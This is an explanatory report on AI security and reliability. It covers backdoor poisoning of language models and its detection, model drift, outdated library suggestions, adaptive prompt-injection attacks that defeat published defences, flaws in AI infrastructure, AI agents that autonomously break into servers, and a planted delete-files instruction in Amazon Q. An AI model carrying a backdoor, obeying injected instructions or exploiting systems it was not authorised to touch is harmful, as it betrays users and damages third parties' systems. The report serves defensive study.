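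Comparing weights might also reveal poisoning. By the researchers' measure, training changed the weights of poisoned models 1.5 to 2.2 times as much as those of clean models. Activations on ordinary requests distinguished poisoned models from clean ones moderately well among the larger models, but hardly at all among the smaller ones. Both methods require a clean model trained in the same way as the suspect model, and few outsiders can reproduce that training.

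### Why poisoned labels cannot install a secret code

A date is an easy trigger to guess. An attacker might prefer to generate triggers with a secret key. Anyone holding the key could produce endless new ones, and nobody else could tell them from ordinary text, so blocking known triggers would be useless.

In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves that an attacker cannot install such a code if the secret condition affects training only through the labels. The attacker takes *m* inputs and labels each as a trigger or not. A training program uses these examples to produce a model that responds to triggers and ignores other inputs, so the program has learned the condition from them. A defender with *m* labelled examples drawn in the same way can run the same program and get a model that recognises the condition about as well.

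The backdoor's own errors limit the defender's. Let *q* be the share of inputs that are triggers, ε₁ the share of triggers that fail to set off the backdoor, and ε₀ the share of other inputs that set it off by mistake. The defender's error rate is then at most

*q* ε₁ + (1 − *q*) ε₀

If half of the inputs are triggers, with ε₁ = 5% and ε₀ = 1%, the defender misjudges at most 3% of inputs. The argument also rules out codes that are too hard to learn, because no efficient program can install a condition through labels if none can learn it from labelled examples.

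Kaneko tested the theorem on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In one test, a list was a trigger if the number in a secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models classified between 86% and 94% of new lists correctly, and the defender's between 85% and 93%. In the other test, the condition depended on a sum of all 16 numbers with secret multipliers. Both sides' models did no better than guessing, although the attacker's had memorised most of their training examples.

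The theorem assumes that the defender has the model's weights, sees all of the model's inputs, and has a representative set of labelled triggers. The triggers are the hardest of these to obtain in practice. In another experiment, a search program called Piccolo proposed likely triggers, and the backdoored model's responses served as the labels. This worked about as well as having the true labels when a trigger consisted of one or two strings, but most runs failed when it consisted of ten, even with 10,000 examples. The experiment also gave Piccolo an advantage by supplying the exact response that the backdoor produced.

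The theorem does not cover an attacker who edits the weights directly, because the secret then reaches the model without passing through labels. Kaneko cites earlier work that built cryptographic codes into a model's weights this way. The theorem therefore provides little assurance about a model downloaded from an untrusted publisher, who could have poisoned the training data, edited the weights or done both.

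### Official guidance and law

In May 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *AI Data Security*. This voluntary guidance recommends tracking provenance, checking hashes, signing approved changes to datasets and restricting who can edit them. It also advises people who publish lists of web data to include a hash for each item.

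*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is also voluntary. It distinguishes between poisoning that lowers general performance, poisoning aimed at particular inputs, backdoors that need a trigger, and direct tampering with a model. The choice of defence depends on the type of attack. For example, checking the training data cannot reveal an edit to the model's weights.

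The European Union's AI Act sets binding rules for high-risk AI systems. Article 10 requires providers to document where their data came from, examine the data for bias, and use data that are representative and "to the best extent possible, free of errors". Article 15 requires appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and, where appropriate, measures against poisoned data and tampered pretrained models. Neither article sets a maximum error rate or prescribes a particular defence.

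Neither duty applies yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, had postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws. Providers who build on another company's model may struggle to satisfy Article 10, because they can document their own post-training data but seldom have access to the pretraining data.

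## Models and algorithms that go out of date

Even clean, well-documented training data describe the world only as it was at the time of collection. Patients, prices and programming tools change afterwards, while a model's weights stay the same. This drift can affect the inputs the model receives, the correct outputs for them, or both.

### How a fixed model becomes less accurate

Suppose an estate agent uses a model to estimate a home's price *y* from a description *x* of its size, age and location. P(*x*) is how often each kind of home comes up for sale, and P(*y* | *x*) is the distribution of prices for homes of that kind.

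If a builder adds thousands of small flats to a town of family houses, P(*x*) changes. The model now has to price many homes of a kind that was rare in its training data, although the price of any given home is the same as before. If interest rates rise instead and every house sells for 10% less, P(*y* | *x*) changes. The model still predicts the old prices, which are now too high, because the homes themselves look the same.

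*Predicting onward care needs at admission to reduce discharge delay* uses "data drift" for a shift in the inputs or in the mix of outcomes, and "concept drift" for a change in the link between inputs and outcomes. Security researchers often use "concept drift" for both.

A model's error rate is an average over the kinds of input it meets:

*E* = Σ P(*x*) × *e*(*x*)

Here *e*(*x*) is the chance that the model is wrong about an input of kind *x*. Input drift changes P(*x*), and concept drift changes *e*(*x*). The earlier classifier was right on 97% of group A and 60% of group B. If group B grows from 5% to 30% of patients, overall accuracy falls from 95.15% to 85.9%, even though accuracy within each group stays the same, because the model's existing weakness on group B now affects a larger share of patients.

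In hospitals, such changes can be gradual, abrupt or seasonal, according to *Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models*. The COVID-19 pandemic changed the mix of patients, the data that hospitals collected and doctors' decisions all at once.

### How quickly models decay

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022), Vela, Sharp and colleagues tested 128 combinations of data set and model. They used 32 data sets, covering weather, flight delays, hospital waiting times and share prices, and four types of model, ranging from linear regression to a neural network. For each combination they simulated 20,000 deployments. In each, they trained a model on one year of data ending on a random date and tested it on data from a random number of days later. They divided the squared error on the later data by the error at the time of training.

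The models decayed in 91% of the combinations of model and dataset. Some got worse slowly, while others worked well for a year and then failed abruptly. On the same weather data, a neural network began to fail after a year while a linear regression stayed accurate. In some cases the typical error remained low but the gap between the best and worst predictions widened, so the average error would not have revealed the problem. A neural network trained on three months of weather data had larger seasonal peaks in its error than one trained on a full year.

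Vela and colleagues conclude that data drift alone cannot explain the decay, and that its true causes lie in the models. The first claim is right in the sense that drift degrades some models much less than others. But a model with fixed weights would keep the same average error forever if neither P(*x*) nor P(*y* | *x*) changed. The researchers had excluded data sets with abrupt changes, so the remaining drift was probably too subtle to see on a chart.

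A model's age alone is a poor guide to how much its accuracy has declined. In *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, researchers in Hong Kong trained a separate model on each year's patients from 2008 to 2017 and tested every model on patients from 2018. The model trained on 2008 data predicted deaths with an AUC of 0.852, compared with 0.878 for the one trained on 2017 data. The model trained on 2013 data had the highest AUC, 0.881, which was less than 0.03 above that of the 2008 model.

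*Episode- and Hospital-Level Modeling of Pan-Resistant Healthcare-Associated Infections* reports that a model for predicting whether a hospital infection will resist all available drugs had an AUC of 0.924 in cross-validation on cases from 2020 to 2023, but only 0.586 on cases from 2024, which is not much better than guessing. Over the same period, the share of fully resistant infections fell from 75.7% to 37.6%. That fall cannot by itself explain the lower AUC, because AUC compares resistant cases with other cases and does not depend on how common each is. It is uncertain how much of the drop in AUC was due to drift, because the 2024 test had only 60 cases and a model that had overfitted the earlier data would also have done badly on new patients.

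Hospitals usually check a model once, before they start using it. *Validation is not enough* argues that this check is weak evidence of later reliability, because a clinical model depends on record-keeping habits, computer settings and care pathways that staff keep changing.

### Malware detectors and the random split

The clearest measurements of decay come from malware detectors, because researchers have large, dated collections of apps and malware writers deliberately change their code.

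Many earlier tests did not show this decay because they split the apps at random into training and test sets. Malware comes in families of similar programs, so a random split usually puts some members of each family in both sets. Testing a detector on relatives of programs it was trained on overstates how well it works in real use, where new families appear after training ends.

*TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) measured how much worse malware detectors perform on apps newer than their training data, using 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, about 10% of them malicious. The F1 score combines the share of flagged apps that are malicious with the share of malicious apps that the detector flags, and is 1 for a perfect detector. When the apps were split at random into training and test sets, a linear detector called Drebin had an F1 score of 0.85, and a neural network using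 the same features had 0.84. When both were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on later ones, their scores fell to 0.47 and 0.36.

Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, extended the record to 2025 with more than a million apps. They trained detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014 and never updated them. These are the average results for LightGBM, a widely used method based on decision trees:

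| Test apps | F1 score | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held back from 2013–2014 | 97.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 59.5% | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 47.2% | 64.1% | 1.3% |

The detector's false alarms became rarer as it aged, so a user who judged it by complaints would have thought it was improving.

F1 dropped sharply between 2016 and 2017, recovered somewhat from 2019 to 2022 and fell again between 2023 and 2024. The drops may be partly an artefact, since F1 tends to fall when malware is scarce and the collection contains unusually little from 2017 and from 2023 onwards. Scarcity does not affect the share of malware missed in this way, so that share is better evidence of decay.

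Newer studies also find that accuracy falls over time. In *Moirae* (2026), a detector trained on apps from 2011 to 2016 was 92.5% accurate on apps from 2017 but 61.5% accurate on apps from 2021. The paper's own system, which observes apps as they run and needs no training on old samples, stayed between about 87% and 92% accurate. However, it missed about 23% of the malware from 2021, partly because some malicious behaviour never started during the observation. In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) found that detectors combining several kinds of information about an app held up better over long gaps between training and testing than detectors using the best single kind.

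### Knowledge cutoffs and outdated code

A language model has a knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data end. The effects are easy to measure in programming, where code that was correct a few years ago may no longer run.

Most programs use libraries, which are packages of ready-made code. Maintainers sometimes mark a library function as deprecated, which warns programmers to use a replacement because a later version may remove it. According to *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026), models go on suggesting deprecated functions because their training data mix old and new code. The paper cites an earlier finding that 37.4% of the library calls GPT-3.5 generated were deprecated, but that model is now several generations old.

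Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, tested ten newer models on 1,000 programming questions from the website Stack Overflow. They asked each model to write a program and state the version of every library it used. Depending on the model, 36.7% to 55.7% of the programs used at least one library version with a publicly catalogued security flaw.

Those rates overstate the models' own mistakes. The researchers used only questions about libraries with at least one recorded flaw, and when a model gave no version, they counted any flaws in the latest release. When GPT-5.4 named versions for 95% of the libraries, 46.2% of its programs contained a known flaw. When it was asked for a separate list of libraries instead, it gave versions for only 6% of them, so nearly all the versions checked were the latest releases, and 28.1% of its programs still contained a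 known flaw. The model's preference for old versions therefore probably accounts for about 18 of the 46.2 percentage points.

The cutoff date explains little of this preference. The median version each model chose was 9 to 31 months older than its cutoff, and between 72% and 91% of the flaws were public before the cutoff. Qwen3.5-397B's self-reported cutoff was January 2026, but its median choice dated from June 2023. Wang and colleagues suggest that older versions appear in far more web pages and code files than recent ones. A model trained to predict typical text will then favor the old version even if its training data included the new one, so a later cutoff alone would not solve the problem.

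Old library versions can also stop a program from running. Python 3.12, released in 2023, no longer includes distutils, a module that many older libraries need during installation. In one test, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote programs with stated library versions. On Python 3.10, 90.8% of these programs installed and passed an automatic check for mismatched functions, compared with 34.2% on Python 3.12.

Wang and colleagues then tried three ways to help the models. They told the models to avoid versions with known flaws, gave them a list of the safest version of each library, or gave them that list and current descriptions of 20 relevant functions. For four of the ten models, the table shows the share of programs with a known flaw.

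| Model | No help | Told to avoid flaws | Given safe versions | Safe versions and function descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46.2% | 44.0% | 10.9% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.5% | 54.8% | 15.0% | 16.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54.0% | 54.6% | 25.0% | 21.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 51.7% | 49.9% | 27.6% | 26.6% |

The instruction had almost no effect, because a model that cannot match version numbers to flaws cannot follow it. The list of versions greatly reduced the risk, but some remained because about 9% of the libraries had no release without a known flaw, and because the models added libraries that were not on the list.

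The function descriptions did little to improve security or compatibility. This is only weak evidence that current documentation is unhelpful in general, because the search program selected descriptions by comparing them with the user's question, which often doesn't mention the functions the answer needs.

Another remedy replaces deprecated functions in the model's output, using a table that lists the replacement for each one. This works only for functions in the table and leaves the outdated knowledge in the model's weights. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* therefore studies further training that makes the model forget the deprecated functions.

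### Defences that attackers learn to avoid

Attackers deliberately change their methods to get past a filter, whereas house prices change without any intent to fool a model. Attackers learn something about what the filter looks for from each blocked attempt, and they can keep trying until one gets through. The filter may still stop the attacks it was built for as well as ever, while those attacks become a smaller share of what it receives.

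Testing a defence against a fixed list of attacks cannot show how well it will withstand attacks adapted to it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read. Against two of the defences, a standard set of attacks had success rates as low as 1%, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 95% of the time. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) summarises a similar study in which each of the eight published defences tested failed against more than half of the adapted attacks.

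A high score against last year's attacks is poor evidence that a filter is safe today. *Beyond Pattern Matching* suggests relying on properties that attackers cannot easily change, such as where a piece of text came from. A buyer can also ask whether the testers knew how the defence worked and had time to adapt their attacks to it.

### Monitoring drift

The most direct way to detect decay is to compare a model's recent answers with the right ones. But the right answers may arrive months later or require an expert's time, so many operators monitor the inputs instead.

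A common measure is the population stability index (PSI). The operator sorts inputs into categories and compares the share in each category at training time, *q*, with the current share, *p*:

PSI = Σ (*p* − *q*) × ln(*p* / *q*)

Suppose half of a hospital's training images came from scanner A and half from scanner B, and the current split is 70/30. Then

PSI = (0.7 − 0.5) × ln(0.7 / 0.5) + (0.3 − 0.5) × ln(0.3 / 0.5) ≈ 0.067 + 0.102 ≈ 0.17

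*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) describes the usual rule of thumb for the population stability index (PSI): a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and anything higher a substantial one. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, gives 0.2 as the upper threshold. A shift from a 50/50 split to 72/28 has a PSI of about 0.21, so it counts as small under the first rule and significant under the second.

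Neither rule accounts for the number of cases. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) cites a better basis for a threshold. If nothing has changed, and the two samples contain *n* and *m* cases in *r* categories, PSI × *nm* / (*n* + *m*) approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with *r* − 1 degrees of freedom, whose average is *r* − 1. With ten categories and 100 patients in each sample, the average PSI from chance alone is 9 / 50 = 0.18, so a hospital using the 0.1 threshold would get frequent false alarms. With two categories and 10,000 patients in each sample, chance would push the PSI above 0.0008 only 5% of the time, so a test based on this formula would detect changes far too small to matter.

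The PSI also fails when a new category appears. If the hospital buys its first scanner C, a single image from it makes the PSI infinite, because scanner C's share of the training data was zero.

Even a correct alarm does not show that accuracy has fallen. If the model is right on 96% of images from scanner A and 90% of those from scanner B, the shift from 50/50 to 70/30 raises its accuracy from 93% to 94.2%. A shift to 30/70 would lower accuracy to 91.8%, with the same PSI of 0.17. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, a study of chest X-ray monitoring, makes the related point that a statistically detectable change may not affect anything the classifier uses, and that a change that does affect the classifier may not make it worse.

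The absence of an alarm does not prove that a model is safe either. Under concept drift, each input category can keep its old share, so the PSI is zero even when the model gives wrong answers. *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* reports a test on 152 later patients, which found no significant change in the inputs or in how many patients became thirsty. The model still ranked patients well, with an AUC of 0.88, but it overestimated the average risk and its predicted probabilities were too extreme. The cause could have been drift or overfitting to the original patients, but an input monitor would have missed the problem in either case.

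Accuracy and inputs therefore need separate checks. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, which used X-rays from when COVID-19 emerged, found that monitoring performance alone did not detect drift in the images well. An operator can use input alarms to decide which cases an expert should label first, and can also have a small random sample labelled regularly to estimate accuracy. With 200 labelled cases and an accuracy near 95%, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a serious decline but not a slight one.

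### Why constant retraining can cause new failures

Retraining on recent data is the obvious remedy for drift, but it needs a steady supply of correct labels, and poisoned data can enter in each round. Vela and colleagues add that a retrained model may lose what it had learned or depend on the random seed. They report that healthcare and other high-risk industries have often avoided automatic retraining for such reasons.

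An update can also break cases that used to work. Researchers call it a negative flip when the old model was right about a case and the new one is wrong. The change in accuracy is the share of cases the update fixes minus the share it breaks, so accuracy can rise despite many negative flips. Suppose a detector classifies 9,000 of 10,000 files correctly, and an update fixes 500 errors but mislabels 300 files that the old version classified correctly. Accuracy still rises from 90% to 92%.

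In *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025) found that detectors updated step by step with new apps missed up to 3–6% of the malware that the previous version had caught. This matters because criminals reuse old malware, sometimes with slight changes. The researchers cut these misses by up to half. They added a penalty to the loss when the new model's output moved away from the old model's, with extra weight on examples the old model had got right. Detection remained competitive in most cases.

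Users of commercial language models have less control, because the supplier decides what changes. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) compared versions of models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. With the same prompt, GPT-5 Mini got 28.0% of the judgments wrong that GPT-4o Mini had got right. For the move from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5, the figure was 5.7%, even though the newer model was better overall.

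It is difficult to predict which answers a model update will break. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied updates to open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. On one set of programming problems, after each update, the new model failed at least 8% of the problems that the old one had solved. No warning sign worked best for every task and update. The new model's confidence was the best one on multiple-choice questions, while differences between the two models' probabilities more often helped with harder mathematics and code. Sheng and Lu also tried sending risky questions back to the old model, but this requires keeping both models running and access to their internal calculations.

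Refusing updates can also leave a system with more errors. In the relevance study, Llama 3.1 got 6.7% of the cases that Llama 3 had judged correctly wrong, while Llama 3 got 21.8% of the cases that Llama 3.1 had judged correctly wrong. Before switching, an operator can test both versions on the same labelled cases and examine each case that only the new version gets wrong, as well as the average results. Some errors are much more harmful than others, so a hospital might reject an update that is slightly more accurate on ordinary X-rays but misses collapsed lungs that the old version detected.

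## Unpatched software beneath the model

Refusing updates to the software that runs a model is more dangerous than refusing a new version of the model, because attackers learn about software flaws from the same public notices as operators. An operator can sensibly refuse a new model version if it makes worse mistakes than the old one.

The hospital's X-ray classifier and any agent built on a language model depend on several layers of software. A flaw exposes different things depending on which layer it is in.

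| Layer | What it does | What a flaw can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Passes work from the operating system to the AI chip | The whole machine, because drivers run with the highest privileges |
| Numerical library | Multiplies and adds large grids of numbers | Data in memory; it can also cause crashes or wrong results |
| Training framework | Adjusts the weights, often across many machines | Training data, weights and computing power |
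| Model-file loader | Reads the weights from a file | Everything that the person opening the file can access |
| Serving program | Receives requests and runs the model | Users' requests, the model and neighbouring machines |
| Agent tools | Connect a model to databases, email and other services | The passwords and keys for those services |

Agent tools are attractive targets because they store many API keys. One example is Langflow, a free program for building AI agents visually, with little code. Help Net Security's *Attackers using Langflow flaw for credential harvesting (CVE-2026-55255)* (2026) describes a flaw that let any logged-in user run another user's agent by supplying its ID. An attacker used the flaw to send other people's agents a prompt to "leak api keys".

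Most of these flaws are ordinary programming mistakes. In *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems*, Staron summarises a study of 3,049 vulnerabilities, many of which came from unchecked inputs, insecure dependencies and poor security settings.

### The exposure window

A flaw's exposure window runs from when attackers develop an exploit (a working method of attack) to when the operator installs a fix. Its length also depends on when somebody discloses the flaw and when the maintainers release the fix.

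Another Langflow flaw, listed in a public catalogue as CVE-2026-33017, let anyone who could reach the server run code on it with a single web request. The advisory appeared on 17 March 2026. According to Techzine's *Langflow RCE flaw exploited within hours, CISA warns*, attackers began looking for vulnerable servers about 20 hours later. They were breaking in within 21 hours and collecting files likely to contain passwords after 24. Nobody had published an exploit, so they probably worked one out from the advisory. Version 1.9.0 fixes the flaw, and CISA gave US federal agencies until 8 April, three weeks after the advisory, to deal with it. Help Net Security reports that an attacker was still making a sustained effort to exploit the flaw in late June.

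By contrast, the flaw in MONAI Label was a zero-day, meaning that attackers exploited it before any fix existed. Research teams use this free program to label medical images and train models on them. This timeline comes from Infobae's *Amazon identifica falla en un software médico, tomaron servidor en 11 minutos* (2026), Mynavi News' *AIエージェントが約11分で未知の脆弱性を発見・悪用、AWSが攻撃の実態を報告* (2026) and The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026).

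| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8–10 September | Attackers find the flaw and break into a university server |
| 19 October | The maintainers add a fix to the source code |
| 18 November | The maintainers publish a security advisory |
| 22 November | The maintainers release the fixed version, 0.8.6 |
| 23 November | CISA adds the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities |

Even an operator who installed version 0.8.6 on the day it came out had been exposed for at least 73 days. For the last 30 days before the advisory, anyone who read the source code changes could have noticed the flaw, but operators who waited for official releases had no fix to install. The best protection was to keep the server off untrusted networks and require a login, which MONAI Label does not do by default.

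Updating does not remove an intruder who is already inside, so the maintainers advise anyone whose old server was reachable from an untrusted network to look for suspicious file changes before putting it back into service.

Most operators are slower than this. Paubox, a healthcare email-security company, reports that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and that the median time to fully fix one rose to 43 days. At that pace, a MONAI Label server would have stayed vulnerable until January 2027.

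Operators cannot install every fix at once and don't need to. In June 2026 CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and let them defer the rest. Agencies must fix the most dangerous flaws within three days, according to the security company Tenable. Paubox reports that at one large agency CISA analysed, only 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade.

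### Why AI teams delay updates

AI software is unusually hard to update one part at a time. The driver, the numerical libraries and the training framework have to be compatible, and some old chips cannot run current versions. Once a team finds a combination that works, the team usually "pins" it by listing the exact version of every library. Pinning also lets researchers repeat an experiment years later, but a pinned library keeps its flaws until someone changes the listed version.

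Teams also worry that an update will change the model's answers even though the weights stay the same. This can happen because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps four significant digits and adds 1.000, 0.0004 and 0.0004. If it starts with the large number, it rounds 1.0004 down to 1.000 both times and ends with 1.000. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.0008 and then 1.001. A new library version may add the same numbers in a different order to save time. The difference rarely matters, but it could change an X-ray's label from "normal" to "needs attention" if its score is close to the cut-off.

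The manufacturer of certified medical software has to show that a change has not harmed safety or performance. A hospital that installs a newer library on its own may be running a combination of software versions that the manufacturer never tested.

These are good reasons to test an update, but not to postpone it indefinitely. A team can compare the old and new software on the same X-rays overnight, as it would two versions of a model. Maintainers can also add only the security fix to an old version, which leaves the calculations unchanged.

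### Model files that run code

Opening a model file can be as risky as running an unknown program. Many developers who use PyTorch, one of the most widely used training frameworks, save their models in a format called pickle. Besides the weights, a pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects. One kind of instruction makes the loader call a specified function with specified inputs. An attacker can specify a function that runs operating-system commands, which run as soon as somebody opens the file, before the model processes any data.

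PyTorch's developers added a restricted loading mode, `weights_only=True`, to prevent this. BeyondMachines' *Critical remote code execution flaw reported in PyTorch Framework* explains that the mode was meant to accept only simple data types, such as lists, dictionaries and tensors (grids of numbers). But the researcher Ji'an Zhou found that a file could still run code in this mode. He points out in his report in the maintainers' advisory, which Docker's *CVE-2025-32434* reproduces, that PyTorch's documentation had described the mode as safe.

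The flaw became public on 18 April 2025. It affects PyTorch up to version 2.5.1, and OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a public database of flaws, rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10. The fixed version, 2.6.0, had been available since January, so teams that updated routinely were already safe, but teams that had pinned 2.5.1 and relied on the restricted mode were not. Ultralytics, whose image-recognition software uses PyTorch, recommended updating in its *Community Notice*. It told users who could not update to assess their own risk and load weights only from official, trusted sources.

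Safer formats leave out the instructions. A safetensors file, for example, starts with a list of the name, shape and position of each grid of numbers, followed by the numbers. The loader only has to copy the numbers into memory and never calls a function named in the file. The format doesn't make the weights trustworthy, since a safetensors file can still contain a model with a backdoor. Some models also come with separate program files, which can be malicious even if the weights file is harmless.

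Pickle causes the same problem when programs use it to exchange messages. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs Exposing Meta, Nvidia, and Microsoft Inference Frameworks* (2025) reports that Meta's software for its Llama models unpickled messages that arrived over the network, so an attacker could send it code to run. Meta fixed its own software in October 2024, but a year later researchers at the security company Oligo found nearly identical code in several popular serving programs, including vLLM, SGLang and Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM. Some developers had copied it directly, and a comment in SGLang's file named vLLM as the origin. When the researchers published their findings, SGLang had only an incomplete fix and Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve had none.

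### Attacks on Ray

Ray is a free framework that divides training and other large jobs among many machines. Anyone who can reach its job interface can run a program through it without a password. Security researchers catalogued this as a flaw, CVE-2023-48022. The maintainers dispute that because they designed Ray for closed, trusted networks, and they never released a direct fix. Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* reports that most scanning tools ignored the flaw because of the dispute, so many teams did not know about it.

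Oligo saw attackers exploiting the flaw in late 2023 and publicly reported the first campaign against Ray in March 2024. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a second campaign, which may have begun in September 2024. The attackers first sent many Ray servers a small job that made each vulnerable server contact them. They then used Ray's own scheduling functions to run their program on every machine in a cluster. The program mined cryptocurrency, searched for cloud passwords and downloaded new instructions every 15 minutes. To avoid attention, the attackers limited it to about 60% of the processors and hid its use of the AI chips from Ray's monitoring page.

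The scale of the campaign is uncertain. Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 230,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet, compared with a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. Daily Security Review's *ShadowRay 2.0 Botnet Campaign Exploits Ray Clusters for Cryptomining* gives a figure of just over 5,000. Some of the servers in the higher count were decoys researchers had set up to observe attackers. Neither figure shows how many servers the attackers controlled.

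A closed network protects Ray only partly. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* describes a second flaw, which let a malicious website or advertisement reach a copy of Ray on a developer's computer through the developer's browser. Ray tried to reject requests from browsers by checking how they identified themselves, but attackers could get around the check in Firefox and Safari. The maintainers did fix this flaw, in version 2.52.0, and CISA gave federal agencies three days to act.

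### Why a model is harder to patch than a library

A programmer can often fix a library by correcting a few lines of code, but undesirable behaviour in a model usually cannot be corrected in one place, because it results from many weights that also affect everything else the model does.

*Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022) gives the example of image classifiers, which make mistakes when somebody adds faint noise to a picture. The winning entry in a competition to solve this problem trained on more than a billion images. Its accuracy fell from 79% to 62%, and altered pictures still fooled it more than half the time. A fix can also make a different attack easier. For instance, a defence meant to stop attackers from hiding a tank from a classifier may help them make it report a tank where there is none.

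Cost is another obstacle. OpenAI noticed a bug that affected its language model GPT-3 but decided that correcting the data and retraining was not worth the estimated $4.6 million. Developers can now change many behaviours more cheaply through post-training, or add a filter around the model, though attackers can learn to avoid it.

Operators can check a library's version number to confirm that it has been fixed. This does not work for models that customers have trained further on their own data, because each copy may respond differently to the same attack. Lohn and Hoffman compare models that suppliers cannot or will not fix to software past its end of support, such as Windows XP, where the user takes on the risk. They recommend measures outside the model, such as a second, independent sensor.

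They also observed that attacks on models were often unreliable outside the laboratory. The attackers who broke into Langflow, MONAI Label and Ray got in through flaws in the ordinary software around the model, so they didn't need to fool the model itself.

### AI systems that find and exploit flaws

The attackers who broke into MONAI Label left most of the work to AI agents. They gave Cairn, a free program that coordinates agents, a list of addresses at East Asian universities and the goal "obtain shell access", meaning the ability to run commands. Amazon, whose security team discovered the campaign, suspects a group linked to China.

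According to Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026), the agents got in after finding that MONAI Label did not check the names of uploaded files, so they could choose a name that placed a file outside the intended folder. They put their first file on the server about 11 minutes after first looking at the program's functions. In a later session, they planted a file that Python runs whenever it starts, then asked MONAI Label to train a model. This started Python, which ran the file and gave the attackers full control of the machine. They would have gained much less if the server had run under an account with limited rights, as the maintainers recommend.

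The 11 minutes are probably not typical, because the flaw was simple and the program had no login by default. The same agents failed against a database at one university after 16 hours and 148 actions. At another university, they tried more than 30,000 username and password combinations without success.

Agents can make up for such failures by trying more targets. *CISA Flags Langflow RCE, Tomcat, and N-central Flaws as Actively Exploited* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes an attacker who tried to break into more than 460 targets, partly by hand and partly with an agent running a DeepSeek model. When a target's restrictive settings blocked an attack on Langflow, the agent looked for flaws in other programs. Security researchers who studied the campaign estimated that the agent chose its targets in minutes and that people would have needed hundreds of hours.

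More capable models can also find flaws that people have missed for years. Becker's Hospital Review's *Anthropic's Mythos could amplify healthcare cyberattacks* summarises a May 2026 white paper by the laboratory company Quest Diagnostics and Health-ISAC, which shares security information among healthcare organisations. The article reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview identified thousands of vulnerabilities, some decades old, and that people with little security training used it to produce working exploits overnight. The white paper warns that hospitals will have less time to install fixes.

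How much less is hard to say. The attacks on Langflow in March began within a day of the advisory, and Techzine's account does not mention any use of AI. Many operators were too slow to patch public flaws even before AI could help attackers. The larger change may be in undisclosed flaws, because operators have no fix to install.

Defenders can use the same tools. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected security and infrastructure organisations, which gave them a chance to find flaws before attackers had a comparable model. Developers also intended Cairn and similar programs for legitimate work, such as testing one's own systems. Amazon advises companies to automate their response to clear signs of an attack and have people supervise the results, since an employee who must approve every step cannot keep up with an agent.

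This helps most when a developer finds a flaw before releasing the software. After release, an attacker needs only one working exploit, while defenders must write a fix, release it and install it on every server. Between 19 October and 22 November, the flaw in MONAI Label had already been found and fixed, but users had to wait for the maintainers to release a version that contained the fix.

### When the update is the attack

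Installing every update immediately is also risky. LiteLLM is a library that lets a program switch between language models from different companies, so it often has access to the keys for all of them. On 24 March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP uploaded versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 to PyPI, the main public store for Python packages. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* reports that both contained a program for stealing passwords and keys.

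The group had obtained LiteLLM's publishing credentials through a security tool. According to Red Sky Alliance's *LiteLLM PYTHON*, LiteLLM's developers used the vulnerability scanner Trivy, which attackers had tampered with a few days earlier. The first malicious version appeared at 10:39 UTC, and PyPI blocked the package at about 13:38. Teams that had pinned an older version avoided the malicious code that automatic installs of the latest version brought in during those three hours.

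In July 2025 somebody planted an instruction in Amazon Q, a coding assistant, to delete the user's files and cloud resources. TechTarget's *What Amazon Q prompt injection reveals about AI security* reports that the altered version was available for two days, although a syntax error would have stopped the command from working.

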